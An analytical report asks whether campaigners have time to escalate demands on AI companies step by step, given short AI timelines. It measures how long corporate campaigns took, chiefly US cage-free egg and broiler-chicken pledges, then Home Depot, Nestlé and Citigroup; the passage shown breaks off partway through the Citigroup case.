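# Campaign Cycle Length and AI Timelines: Is There Time to Escalate Demands on AI Companies?

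## The question and its terms

A corporate campaign is organised pressure on a named company to adopt a specific policy, usually through its reputation, customers, staff or investors. Animal-welfare and environmental groups have run such campaigns for decades, mostly by securing a modest promise first and returning later for a costlier one. In the best-known example, cage-free eggs, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) credits the campaigns with much of the rise in the cage-free share of American hens from 10% to 46%. Some campaigners now want to use the same method on AI companies to limit the dangers of advanced AI, but they may not have time to escalate their demands in steps.

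If each step takes ten years, a group that begins the first of three successive steps at the end of 2026 will finish the third at the end of 2056. Several forecasters, however, expect AI to automate AI research within five years. In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding to the middle of 2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely to arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. Others doubt such forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI does far worse on real work than they imply.

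If the shorter forecasts are right, a campaigner has time for less than half of one ten-year step. But the thirty-year figure assumes that each step takes ten years and that no step can start until the previous one has ended. These assumptions may not hold for AI companies.

### How a campaign moves a company

In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League, an American animal charity, sat down with executives of Carrefour, one of the two largest retailers in France. Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance Has Helped Free Hundreds of Millions of Chickens from Cages* recounts the meeting. Ross spoke for the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups. His ask, which is the campaigners' word for the specific demand they make of a company, was that Carrefour stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refused, the alliance and its French member L214 would send protesters in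 chicken costumes to its headquarters and shops, buy advertisements, and do their best to make shoppers associate the brand with cruelty. The two sides could not agree on a deadline and Ross left deflated. A few months later Carrefour agreed to go entirely cage-free in France, and its main competitors soon followed. Ross says that the alliance wins the overwhelming majority of its commitments like this, by negotiation, without ever launching the campaign it threatens. (Open Philanthropy funds the alliance, so this is a friendly account.)

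Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduced an encounter of this kind to an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward if the company meets it, and a harm if the company refuses. Let π(x₀) be the company's profit under its current practices, π(x_D) its profit once it has met the demand, r the value of the reward and h the cost of the harm. A company that weighs only these things concedes if and only if

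π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

A company complies if the cost of complying, π(x₀) − π(x_D), is no greater than r + h. Suppose a grocer would lose $10 million by changing its egg supplier, and public praise from the campaigners is worth $2 million to it. It will comply if it expects the campaign to cost it at least $8 million.

A campaign can harm a company without reducing its sales. Baron and Diermeier report that the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, avoids the word "boycott" because it finds it too hard to prove to a company that sales have fallen, and targets the company's reputation instead. Activists can also hinder recruitment by mobilising students, criticise executives by name, or create enough uncertainty to make raising capital more expensive for the company.

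*Corporate Campaigns*, a research report on how large a demand animal advocates should make, draws on studies of scandals and campaigns to estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a successful campaign costs the companies involved 1% to 5% of their value. For American food and grocery retail, which the report values at $750 billion, that is between $7.5 billion and $37.5 billion. Moving the country's egg industry out of cages would take an estimated $6 billion of investment, so the potential loss exceeds the investment even at the low end, though not by much. The comparison is rough and probably overstates the campaigners' leverage, because the studies cover notable cases that drew press coverage and public-facing companies with a good name to lose. It also compares a loss to retailers with an investment that egg producers would have to make.

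The calculation doesn't cover every case. Some managers concede against the company's interest because they share the campaigners' aims. Sometimes no threat is big enough because nobody yet knows how to do what the campaigners want. *Corporate Campaigns* gives the example of chick culling in the egg industry. A campaign to end the practice would have been futile ten years earlier because the alternative technology was still in development.

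### Cheap commitments and costly constraints

A cheap commitment is a promise a company can keep without giving up much, while a costly constraint makes it give up money, speed or capability. The US egg campaigns produced both. Open Philanthropy's retrospective, *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, includes among the early wins promises by fast-food chains such as IHOP and Burger King to buy 2% to 5% of their eggs from cage-free farms. The pledges that made the campaign famous were for 100%, which is twenty to fifty times as expensive if the extra cost per egg stays the same.

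The commitment that takes an AI company the least effort is typically a document. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that presses AI companies to govern themselves better, opened its first campaign in June 2024 against Cognition, a start-up that makes autonomous coding agents. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024), who founded the group, complained that Cognition had told the public virtually nothing about how, or whether, it would evaluate the risks of its product. A company can answer that complaint by publishing a safety policy, which takes some staff time. But Johnston has graded the policies that AI companies have published, and found both their quality and the companies' compliance much worse than he had hoped. He also notes the more generous view that companies are trying out practices which regulators could later make compulsory.

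The more demanding counterpart is a promise not to train a model until a stated safeguard exists. The company loses time while its rivals carry on, and nobody can work out the cost of a lost lead in AI in advance, as a grocer can with its egg bill. If the safeguard has yet to be invented, the demand partly resembles the one about culling chicks. The difference is that an AI company can always comply by not training the model, though it may have no idea how long it will have to wait.

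How much a demand costs a company is a separate question from how vague it is. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of the evidence on corporate outreach, concludes that the method probably works better when the ask is simple, tangible and auditable. "Cage-free" qualifies because an inspector can see whether a farm has cages. "Publish a safety policy" qualifies too, but only for the act of publishing; outsiders will have more trouble finding out whether staff follow the policy. "Do not train until the safeguard exists" is only as auditable as the definition of the safeguard, which campaigners would have to write.

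### Why campaigners escalate in steps

Multi-cycle escalation means winning a less costly ask first and using that win to secure costlier ones in later campaign cycles. A cycle is the whole course of one ask, from first preparation to delivery. A costly-first demand asks for the costly constraint in the first cycle.

Campaigners usually defend the stepwise approach on practical grounds. Early wins train organisers. Students who got universities to go cage-free, for example, later led the corporate campaigns. Early wins also get companies used to conceding. After food companies promised to phase out gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows, advocates filed shareholder proposals thanking them, to encourage the companies' leaders to see themselves as on the animals' side. Finally, early wins create the suppliers or standards that the next demand requires. The 2% to 5% pledges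 led egg producers to build some cage-free capacity, which made it easier to expand supply later.

All of this is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. These examples come from Open Philanthropy's retrospective, which presents them as subjective and somewhat loose impressions, and Open Philanthropy had funded many of the campaigns. Nobody ran the same campaigns without the early steps for comparison. The history is also less like a ladder than the theory suggests. Whole Foods and Unilever made early pledges of 100% in the same phase in which the fast-food chains were promising a few per cent.

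The evidence from after the egg pledges is mixed. Advocates had hoped that years of cage-free work, and the standards, labels and supply that came from it, would speed up their next big demand, better conditions for chickens raised for meat. Open Philanthropy reports that it has helped less than they hoped. But Carrefour later approached the alliance about switching its quail eggs to cage-free, which nobody had campaigned for.

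Escalating demands in steps may have drawbacks. *Corporate Campaigns* cites a finding from economics that outside pressure tends to weaken people's own motives to act, which would make a company that conceded under threat less willing next time. Animal Charity Evaluators warns that the public and the press can tire of repeated campaigns and that small reforms might leave people complacent, although the studies it reviewed found that welfare reforms had a negligible or slightly positive effect on public attitudes.

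Baron and Diermeier's model gives a more formal reason to ask for a limited amount at a time. In their worked example, where the company's costs and the activist's benefits both rise in proportion to the change, the activist's best demand equals the company's current practice plus a fixed increment. A company that has already improved therefore faces a higher demand, still one increment above its current practice. The increment shrinks with the square of what each unit of change costs the company, so if change is twice as expensive, the best demand is only a quarter as far from current practice. The activist could get more by threatening more, but beyond that point the extra threat costs the activist more than the extra concession is worth. The model covers a single encounter in which no organisers learn and no suppliers build anything, so it omits the practical case for escalating in steps.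 It also has no deadline, which the AI forecasts would add.

### Transformative AI and timelines

The deadline that worries campaigners is the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the driving technology, for example in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

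The definition concerns effects on the world, so a system might qualify while lacking many human abilities. It is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

In this report, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A careful timeline spreads probabilities over many years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He therefore considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events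 come later.

Forecasters tend to predict narrower markers than transformative AI because they are easier to define. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say automated coding arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They say the superhuman AI researcher arrives, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Either could come some time before any industrial revolution. These markers matter to campaigners because the threat of losing staff is one way to put pressure on a company, and a company that no longer needs its researchers has much less to fear from their resignations.

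In the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. A costly constraint would slow it, so the time available depends partly on whether a campaign succeeds. But one company holding back would add little time if its competitors did not.

### Questions that people run together

People who argue for making the largest demands immediately often infer this directly from the shortage of time. For example, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no more time for appeasement and that a pause in AI development should become politically plausible. This conclusion may be right, but it depends on three separate judgements.

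Whether there is time for several campaign cycles depends on how long a cycle lasts, whether cycles can overlap, and when the deadline falls.

Whether campaigners can win a costly ask first depends on their leverage. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, a short timeline does not by itself raise h or lower the cost of complying, so campaigners may have too little time to build up from smaller asks and still lack the leverage to win a costly one first. Public opinion offers a little evidence, though it doesn't measure what a company would concede. In survey results that a commenter posted under *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, 51% of the public supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% thought that AI should be regulated and 21% did not. The milder demand is more popular, but by less than one might have guessed.

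A failed campaign for a costly constraint could use up money and credibility, and teach companies that they can wait out such campaigns. It could also help. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement, brought Britain's 2050 target for net-zero emissions into the mainstream by demanding 2025, though he gave no evidence of a causal link. A third worried about asking for too little, because weaker regulation would convince people the danger was under control and reduce support for anything stronger.

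PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group answers the objection that a pause is unachievable by saying that it is building an organised constituency that cares about catastrophic risks from AI, and that such a constituency helps any serious safety policy. This is a reason to think that failing to win a pause would do no harm, but not that a company or a government will agree to one.

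The answers can combine in unexpected ways. A campaigner might believe that there is too little time for three cycles, that no AI company will accept a costly constraint under outside pressure, and that a failed attempt would make the company less willing to grant smaller requests. She would then ask for safety policies and try to get them quickly. Another might think decades remain and still start with the costly demand, because he expects to lose nothing if the company refuses.

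## The parts of a campaign cycle, measured on cage-free eggs

When people say that a campaign step takes ten years, they may mean any of four periods: the preparation a group needs before it can threaten a large company, the pressure until companies make a pledge, the pledge-to-delivery lag while companies carry it out, or the wait before the group's next ask.

Different people control the length of each part. Campaigners decide how long to prepare, although a shortage of money or a vote in Congress can delay them. During the pressure phase, they choose the target and the date, and the company chooses when to give in. After the pledge, the company sets the deadline, but it can't deliver faster than its suppliers can build cage-free housing. Campaigners control the wait before the next ask, which can be negative because they don't have to hold that ask until a company has delivered on the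 last one.

Cage-free egg campaigns in the United States are a good case for measuring all four parts, because campaigners, companies and the government have recorded dates and counts for each.

| Part | Who controls its length | US cage-free eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The movement | 2005 to the end of 2014 |
| Pressure until the pledge | The movement and the company | Early 2015 to the end of 2016 |
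| Pledge-to-delivery lag | The company and the physical supply chain | Most deadlines in 2025; about 48% of hens cage-free by mid-2026 |
| Wait before the next ask | The movement | None; the next ask began in 2016 |

### Ten years of groundwork

Before 2005 the American animal movement mostly ignored farm animals, according to Open Philanthropy. The Humane League did not yet exist, and Mercy for Animals, which later ran many of the egg campaigns, had two people. Between 2005 and 2011 the Humane Society of the United States (HSUS), a much larger charity, won the early company pledges, while students won over the universities. In 2008 advocates also got a measure onto the California ballot that effectively banned battery cages, the small wire cages in which most American hens then lived.

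In 2011 HSUS made a deal with the United Egg Producers, the industry's trade association. The producers would stop defending battery cages, and both sides would lobby for a national law requiring larger "enriched" cages and labels showing how the hens had lived. The ballot campaigns stopped, and HSUS turned its corporate campaigners mainly to gestation crates for pigs. The pork and beef industries feared the precedent and lobbied against the law. Congress refused to pass it in 2014, and the deal fell apart. Advocates needed several more months to finish their other campaigns before they could return to cages.

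Those three years count towards the ten years of preparation because they weren't a complete loss. From 2012 advocates won promises on gestation crates from more than 60 large food companies, including McDonald's and Costco, which both later made pledges about eggs. But some of the ten years went into founding organisations and training people, which a movement doesn't have to do again for its second ask. Ten years is how long preparation took a movement that began with almost nothing, so it is a poor guide to how long an established one needs.

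The starting date is also partly a matter of choice. THL UK, the British branch of The Humane League, dates Britain's first cage-free campaigning to the 1960s. Only 52% of the country's laying hens were out of cages in 2017, and about 83% are now. Counting preparation from the first British campaigners would make it half a century long.

### Two years of pledges

The first big American commitments came in early 2015 from Aramark and Sodexo, which run canteens for universities and other institutions. Costco followed. In September McDonald's promised to go cage-free in North America, and within months advocates had pledges from Taco Bell, Wendy's and other chains. At the start of 2016 four advocacy groups received $3 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, which let them run more and bigger campaigns at once. A few months later Safeway, Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart gave in. By the end of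 the year all 25 of the largest grocers had made pledges.

More than 200 companies had made pledges in under two years. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that these would affect about 225 million hens, or 70% of the country's non-organic flock. Earlier pledges had covered less than 5%.

Open Philanthropy gives several reasons for the speed. The main groups agreed, for the first time, to concentrate on one issue, so companies no longer received a different demand from each group. They worked through the industry sector by sector, from food service to fast food to manufacturers to grocers, so each company could watch its direct competitors sign. The campaigns also started just as California's ban and a law covering eggs sold in the state took effect, on 1 January 2015. Voters had approved the ban more than six years earlier.

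Open Philanthropy also concedes that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once campaigners had won the early pledges, which came before its grants. If so, the grants shortened the pressure phase by less than the dates suggest.

Another likely reason is that the companies were promising changes that were years away. Chick-fil-A, the chicken-sandwich chain, pledged in 2016 and gave itself until the end of 2026, as Refrigerated & Frozen Foods reported at the time. If a company discounts future money at 8% a year, postponing the whole cost by ten years reduces its present value by 54%, because 1/1.08¹⁰ is about 0.46. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a much weaker threat is enough when complying costs that much less. The real saving is smaller, because companies spread the change over the decade. Campaigners may have won quick pledges partly by accepting long lags. A campaigner who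 expects transformative AI within a few years can't offer an AI company a ten-year deadline, so she should expect to need more leverage than the egg campaigners did.

### The pledge-to-delivery lag

Egg producers have to build a different kind of barn to supply cage-free eggs. Fortune (2015) featured a farmer who had borrowed $200,000 for one new cage-free house. The egg producer Gemperle Farms planned to spend eight years converting all its production to cage-free or organic, and the grocers' section of the Retail Council of Canada drew up a ten-year plan. O'Keefe lists both plans in the trade press. A buyer the size of Walmart can't switch to cage-free eggs faster than producers can build these barns, even if its managers sincerely want to.

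Smaller buyers can switch faster. Viking, a cruise line, bought 99% cage-free eggs within a year of publishing its commitment and completed the switch by early 2025, according to The Humane League's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). By then others had already paid for the barns. Among food manufacturers, Danone finished in 2020, Hain Celestial in 2021, Hershey in 2022 and Campbell's in 2025, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). McDonald's, one of the largest egg buyers in the country, took about nine years. The time between a company's commitment and its delivery has therefore ranged from one year to about ten, and some companies have never delivered.

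The national change has been large and slow. The cage-free share of the flock grew from less than 5% in 2010 (United Egg Producers, *Facts & Stats*) to about 48% in May 2026 (Iowa Egg Council, *Egg Industry Statistics*). The share was still around 10% when the pledges began, so most of the growth came after them.

The cage-free share has risen unevenly. It jumped from 38.5% to 45.7% in the year to June 2025, which The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025) called the highest in American history. Bird flu probably caused some of the jump. About 75% of the birds that died of the disease in recent years lived in cages, though only about 55% of hens did, according to Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026*. The disease therefore raised the cage-free share without any new cage-free barns. The Humane League counted 155 million hens still in cages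 that June. By July 2026 there were about 163 million, based on subtracting the 149 million cage-free hens that USDA (2026) counted from the 312 million table-egg layers in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). The numbers of caged and cage-free hens both rose over the year.

Companies are also well behind what they promised. USDA's 149 million includes 22 million organic hens, which would have been cage-free anyway because organic standards require it. The remaining 127 million are 56% of the 225 million hens that the pledges were supposed to affect. The cage-free flock grew by about 18 million in the year to July 2026. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than five further years, and some of last year's growth was probably farmers restocking after bird flu. Full delivery would then come at least fifteen years after the 2016 pledges, and the companies that have dropped their pledges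 could delay it further.

The pledges did not produce all 127 million either. Ten states ban battery cages, restrict the sale of eggs from caged hens, or do both, and Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that data of this kind cannot prove that corporate outreach caused the shift. USDA economists expected bans on the sale of non-compliant eggs to affect nearly 25% of Americans by 2026, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*. If those people eat an average number of eggs, the sales bans could account for at most about 25 of the 48 percentage points. Organic hens account for another 7, so at least 16 points, or some 50 million hens, must come from pledges and from shoppers who choose to pay more. The pledges' contribution is therefore very uncertain. Laws and pledges also help each other, since barns that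 farmers build for California can supply McDonald's. Campaigners also won some of the laws.

### Counting companies and counting hens

The Humane League and its partners prefer a different measure, which looks much better. As of July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free commitments worldwide that had deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% the year before.

The 92% is a share of companies, while the 48% is a share of hens. If nine companies that each buy the eggs of 100,000 hens keep their pledges, and a tenth that buys the eggs of 9 million hens doesn't, 90% of the commitments are fulfilled but 9% of the hens are cage-free. When Betts (2025) announced the 92% on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter raised this problem and suggested reporting the share of all pledging companies' eggs that the successful companies handle. He also pointed out that the two annual rates came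 from different months, April in one year and July in the next. Betts replied that the report had been late and that April figures would also have shown a rise.

The 92% is also a worldwide figure, and it leaves out companies whose deadlines had not yet arrived. There were many of these because 2025 was the largest deadline year on record, with more than 1,000 commitments due, according to Open Wing Alliance (2026). Companies that chose early deadlines may also have found the change easiest. The American share includes the hens of companies that never made a commitment, so it understates the progress of those that did.

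Results since the 2025 deadlines are mixed. Most food manufacturers kept their promises, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026), but Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood have removed their policies altogether. Kroger, whose pledge was one of the biggest wins of 2016, missed its 2025 date, according to *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* by Humane World for Animals (formerly HSUS). Counting companies understates the effect of Kroger's miss because it gives Kroger the same weight as a bakery. In September 2026, The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* was asking supporters to write to six companies it accused of abandoning their commitments, including Unilever, whose pledge was among the earliest.

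Chick-fil-A's retreat is the best-known. The company now says it is "uncertain" whether it can meet the 2026 deadline, and blames bird flu and "numerous industry dynamics". It will keep serving cage-free eggs where state law requires them. It hasn't disclosed what share of its eggs is cage-free, and it declined to comment further to Fox News (*Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*, 2026). The bird-flu explanation is weak, since the disease hit caged flocks harder and both McDonald's and Starbucks had finished switching by 2024. Cost is a weak excuse too, since Tasting Table puts the average extra cost at 1.6 cents an egg. The promise to obey state law may be the most telling detail, because it shows how little the pledge still binds the company after ten years.

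Outsiders can't always tell which companies have kept their pledges, even when the demand is as easy to check as cage-free eggs. The Open Wing Alliance put Shake Shack, a burger chain, on its January 2026 list of restaurant companies that had not published proof of meeting their 2025 deadlines. But Tasting Table names it among the chains that have found plenty of cage-free eggs. Both may be right if Shake Shack switched without reporting it, or switched in one country but not others.

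### The next ask came before the eggs did

Chickens raised for meat, called broilers, were the obvious next step. They far outnumber laying hens, and breeders have made them grow very fast. The average American broiler went to market at 112 days and 2.5 pounds in 1925, and at 48 days and 6.2 pounds in 2015. Fortune, which gives these figures, was already calling fast growth "the next front" in December 2015, when the fast-food chains had only just committed to cage-free eggs.

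Companies adopted the first policies almost immediately. Whole Foods and Bon Appétit Management, a catering company, adopted US broiler standards in the first quarter of 2016, and a major poultry company made an announcement at the end of the second quarter (HSUS, 2016). In July the American branch of Compassion in World Farming, a charity that negotiates with food companies, held a one-day forum on broiler welfare for 19 food businesses (CIWF USA, 2017). In November Compass Group USA and Aramark promised that by 2024 they would buy only slower-growing chickens, kept at lower densities and in better surroundings. The Poultry Site's *Welfare Group Wants ‘Broiler Revolution’ to Follow Cage-Free Egg Switch* (2016) reported both pledges and Compassion in World Farming's hope that others would follow.

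These dates show that the cycles overlapped. Campaigners won broiler pledges in the same year as the largest egg pledges, about nine years before most of the egg deadlines. Aramark made its first large cage-free commitment in early 2015 and its first broiler commitment in November 2016, when the cage-free commitment was still years from delivery.

In 2017 advocacy groups agreed on a common standard, the Better Chicken Commitment. Companies that sign it promise to use slower-growing breeds, keep no more than 30 kilograms of chicken per square metre of floor, provide natural light, perches and things to peck at, stun the birds with gas before slaughter, accept outside audits, and report every year. The deadline in Britain and the rest of Europe was 2026. The same groups ran this campaign much as they had run the one for eggs, and they could skip most of the preparation because they had already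 done it. Gunther (2017), in *For broiler chickens, a better future?*, described Mercy for Animals doing the undercover investigations, The Humane League mobilising students and local activists, and HSUS and Compassion in World Farming negotiating. He expected them to win again.

Meeting the standard costs far more than switching to cage-free eggs. Before the standard, nearly all British broilers were kept at 38 kilograms per square metre. Reducing that to 30 requires about 27% more floor space for the same weight of chicken. Slower-growing birds also occupy the shed for longer and eat more to reach the same weight. The restaurant companies that oppose these birds cite feed, resource use and greenhouse-gas emissions, and don't give a cost per bird. Compassion in World Farming replies that many of the environmental claims leave out wider social and ecological benefits.

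The harder obstacle is that no single buyer can arrange the supply. Ruth Edge, KFC's head of sustainability in Britain, told the trade press that the company buys cuts, not whole birds, so it depends on other buyers to take the rest of the chicken. Because the supermarkets had not moved to slower-growing birds, she said, "we essentially can't access it." KFC had an interest in saying so, but other companies had the same trouble. Compassion in World Farming tracked 93 of the most influential European signatories, and in April 2025 Poultry News reported that 35 were less than 20% of the way to slower-growing breeds. Another 29 had published no progress on anything.

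In February 2026 eight British hospitality companies, which between them owned 18 brands including KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Popeyes and Wagamama, left the Better Chicken Commitment together. They set up the Sustainable Chicken Forum, an industry body that aims to improve welfare without requiring a change of breed, as Poultry World's *UK: Major chains move from Better Chicken Commitment to Sustainable Chicken Forum* describes. Compassion in World Farming had offered them more time, so the length of the deadline was not the only problem. Leaving as a group also made it harder for campaigners to single one of them out. This reversed the method that had worked on eggs, where each company signed because its rivals had.

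The commitment has not failed across the board. THL UK compares British production in 2017 with production in 2026:

| Term of the commitment | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural light and enrichment | Absent for the vast majority of birds | About 95% of birds |
| 30 kg per square metre or less | About 5% of production | About 80%, or somewhat more |
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |

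Lower density costs money, but most of the industry adopted it, largely because the big supermarkets did. A retailer can pay its farmers to put fewer birds in the same kind of shed, but changing the breed requires breeders, farmers and the buyers of every part of the chicken to coordinate. The gain on breed was about five percentage points in nine years. These figures are the campaigners' own estimates, from a post partly addressed to donors, and the density figure rests on "industry insight". THL UK thinks the improvements would probably not have happened without the campaigns, but there is no comparison to test this against.

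THL UK also admits that it "overestimated how quickly corporate commitments" would change broiler breeds. It had modelled its broiler strategy on the cage-free campaigns, in which it thought companies had put their promises into practice fairly quickly. When the groups wrote the broiler commitment in 2017, the great majority of egg deadlines were still years away, so nobody could have known how many large companies would keep even the easier promise. Starting a second ask early saves time, but a movement then has to set the terms of that ask before it knows how well companies will keep their first commitments.

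### What "a decade per step" can mean

The egg campaign took about ten years to prepare, less than two to win the pledges, and another ten to reach the main deadlines, by which time only a little over half of the promised hens had left their cages. The whole cycle lasted twenty years. "A decade per step" is therefore roughly right for preparation or delivery alone, but it is far too long for winning pledges and only half the length of the full cycle.

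How many steps fit into a given period depends on which parts of the cycle a movement has to repeat. If campaigners had waited for companies to switch to cage-free eggs before asking for better treatment of broiler chickens, they would have begun in 2025 or later. Instead they began in 2016, using the organisations and contacts they already had, and large companies were signing pledges within months. Campaigners who need only further promises could plan on about two years per step, if the groundwork is already done. Those who need companies to carry out each change before they ask for the next would need to plan on ten years or more.

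The faster schedule carries a risk seen in the broiler campaign, where companies signed the more expensive promise about as readily as the cheaper one, then dropped its most expensive term as the deadline approached. In most campaigns, including environmental ones, a pledge that half succeeds is still worth having because there will still be hens or forests to campaign for afterwards. But a promise to hold back a dangerous AI model is worth little unless the company keeps it when it has such a model.

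One country's egg industry is also not a safe basis for a general rule. Open Philanthropy calls the cage-free campaigns an unusual success, so two years may be close to the fastest that a movement can collect pledges from a whole industry.

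## How long other corporate campaigns took

American egg campaigners got their pledges in under two years, then waited a decade for producers to build barns. Either pace could be specific to eggs. The table shows the dates of fully or partly successful campaigns in other industries. It lists the Home Depot campaign's two demands separately and gives the palm oil industry its own row.

| Campaign | First public demand | Concession | Delivery | What it cost the company |
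|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon, animal testing | April 1980 | Research money by 1982; end of testing in 1989 | Same year, for the end of testing | $750,000 over three years, then a change of safety tests |
| Home Depot, old-growth redwood | February 1997 | May 1997 | Claimed at once; campaigners disagreed | Little, since other woods were on sale |
| Home Depot, all old-growth wood | October 1997 | August 1999 | Due by the end of 2002; incomplete in 2003 | Tracing its wood and dropping some suppliers |
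| Citigroup, forest and fossil-fuel finance | April 2000 | Truce in April 2003, policy in January 2004 | In use by March 2005; disputed in 2011 | Some lending business |
| Brazilian traders, Amazon soy | By 2006 | 2006 | Worked within the first decade; traders left in January 2026 | Little for traders, more for farmers |
| Nestlé, palm oil | March 2010 | May 2010 | Behind schedule eight years later | An audit and cancelled contracts |
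| Palm oil, large brands together | 2008 | Promises to end deforestation by 2020 | Off track with under two years left | Tracing supplies and changing suppliers |

In every case with a clear starting date, campaigners targeting a single company won a concession within four years, and in two cases they won one within about two or three months. Companies took longer to deliver what they had conceded, and some never finished.

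### Quick wins with long histories

Greenpeace published a report on Nestlé's use of palm oil from cleared Indonesian rainforest on 17 March 2010, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Greenpeace claims sweet victory over Nestle* (2010). It also released a spoof of a KitKat advertisement and sent about 100 activists, some in orang-utan costumes, to Nestlé's offices and factories. Nestlé suspended its direct contracts with its main palm oil supplier overnight, according to Greenpeace's *Nestle concedes its products play part in rainforest destruction* (2010). Two months later, on 17 May, it went further and agreed to invite a non-profit group to audit its supply chain and to cancel contracts with any firm it found clearing rainforest for palm oil, according to The Independent's *Online protest drives Nestlé to environmentally friendly palm oil* (2010).

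Greenpeace says it won its Nestlé campaign in "just eight weeks". But it had already spent several years campaigning for a halt to deforestation in Indonesia, and had targeted Unilever over the same supplier in 2008, according to Engaging Networks' *Greenpeace UK giving the orangutan a break*. Nestlé could also concede quickly because it only had to promise to change whom it bought from. Tracing its suppliers several steps down the chain took longer. IFT's *Greenpeace report finds global brands not on track to meet palm oil* reports that, less than two years before the 2020 deadline, Greenpeace found brands across the industry well behind, though Nestlé and Unilever had at least been open about it.

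The length of the campaign against Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, depends on when one starts counting. Rainforest Relief, a smaller group that also campaigned against the chain, says Rainforest Action Network (RAN) first pressured the company in 1991 over a tropical plywood called lauan. A sympathetic vice-president began moving the company towards certified wood, but the work lapsed after he left around 1994.

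In February 1997 Rainforest Action Network (RAN), the Sierra Club and Greenpeace launched a boycott of redwood from old-growth forests and wrote to 7,000 lumber dealers, contractors and architects, according to BuildingGreen's *Old-Growth Redwood Boycott* (1997). Home Depot announced in May that it had stopped selling the wood. Builders used it mainly for decks, hot tubs and trim, and Awareness Magazine's *News from Rainforest Action Network* noted that many alternatives were already on the market.

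In October 1997 RAN began a wider campaign against all old-growth wood, with Home Depot as a prominent target, according to World Rainforest Movement (1997). A year later protesters appeared at 75 Home Depot stores on a single day. On 26 August 1999 the company promised to stop selling old-growth wood by 2002, according to Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*. The concession came ten months after the national protests, 22 months after the wider campaign began, and eight years after the dispute over plywood.

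The database partly credits Home Depot's concession to a shareholder vote in May 1999, which it reports as nine to one for ending the sales. Trillium Asset Management, which filed the resolution, says the resolution received 11% support, so the database probably has the result backwards. Home Depot conceded three months after its shareholders rejected the proposal.

Home Depot's competitors then moved quickly. The threat of a campaign was enough for Lowe's, according to Fortune's *The Mosquito In The Tent* (2004), and IKEA had signed up within a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling*. Home Depot itself only partly delivered. It cut its purchases of Indonesian lauan by 70% but did not plan to stop importing the wood, according to TTJ's *Do better on sustainable wood, greens tell Home Depot*.

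Later events do not fit the idea that one concession leads to the next. After the win, RAN took its method to other companies, writing to Citigroup eight months later. NRDC (2022), an American environmental group, complained that Home Depot's forest policy was still essentially the one from 1999.

### Waiting for an opening at Citigroup

On 13 April 2000, RAN wrote to Citigroup, then the world's largest project-finance bank, asking it to stop financing projects that extracted fossil fuels and destroyed forests. The bank agreed to meet the group a month later and kept meeting it for two years. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup* reports that RAN's executive director thought these were discussions rather than negotiations. Meanwhile, students boycotted the bank's recruitment events and customers cut up their credit cards.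 The people RAN met had little authority. According to Baron and Yurday (2004), in *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (B)*, RAN's campaign manager, Ilyse Hogue, was convinced that nobody able to make a decision was paying attention.

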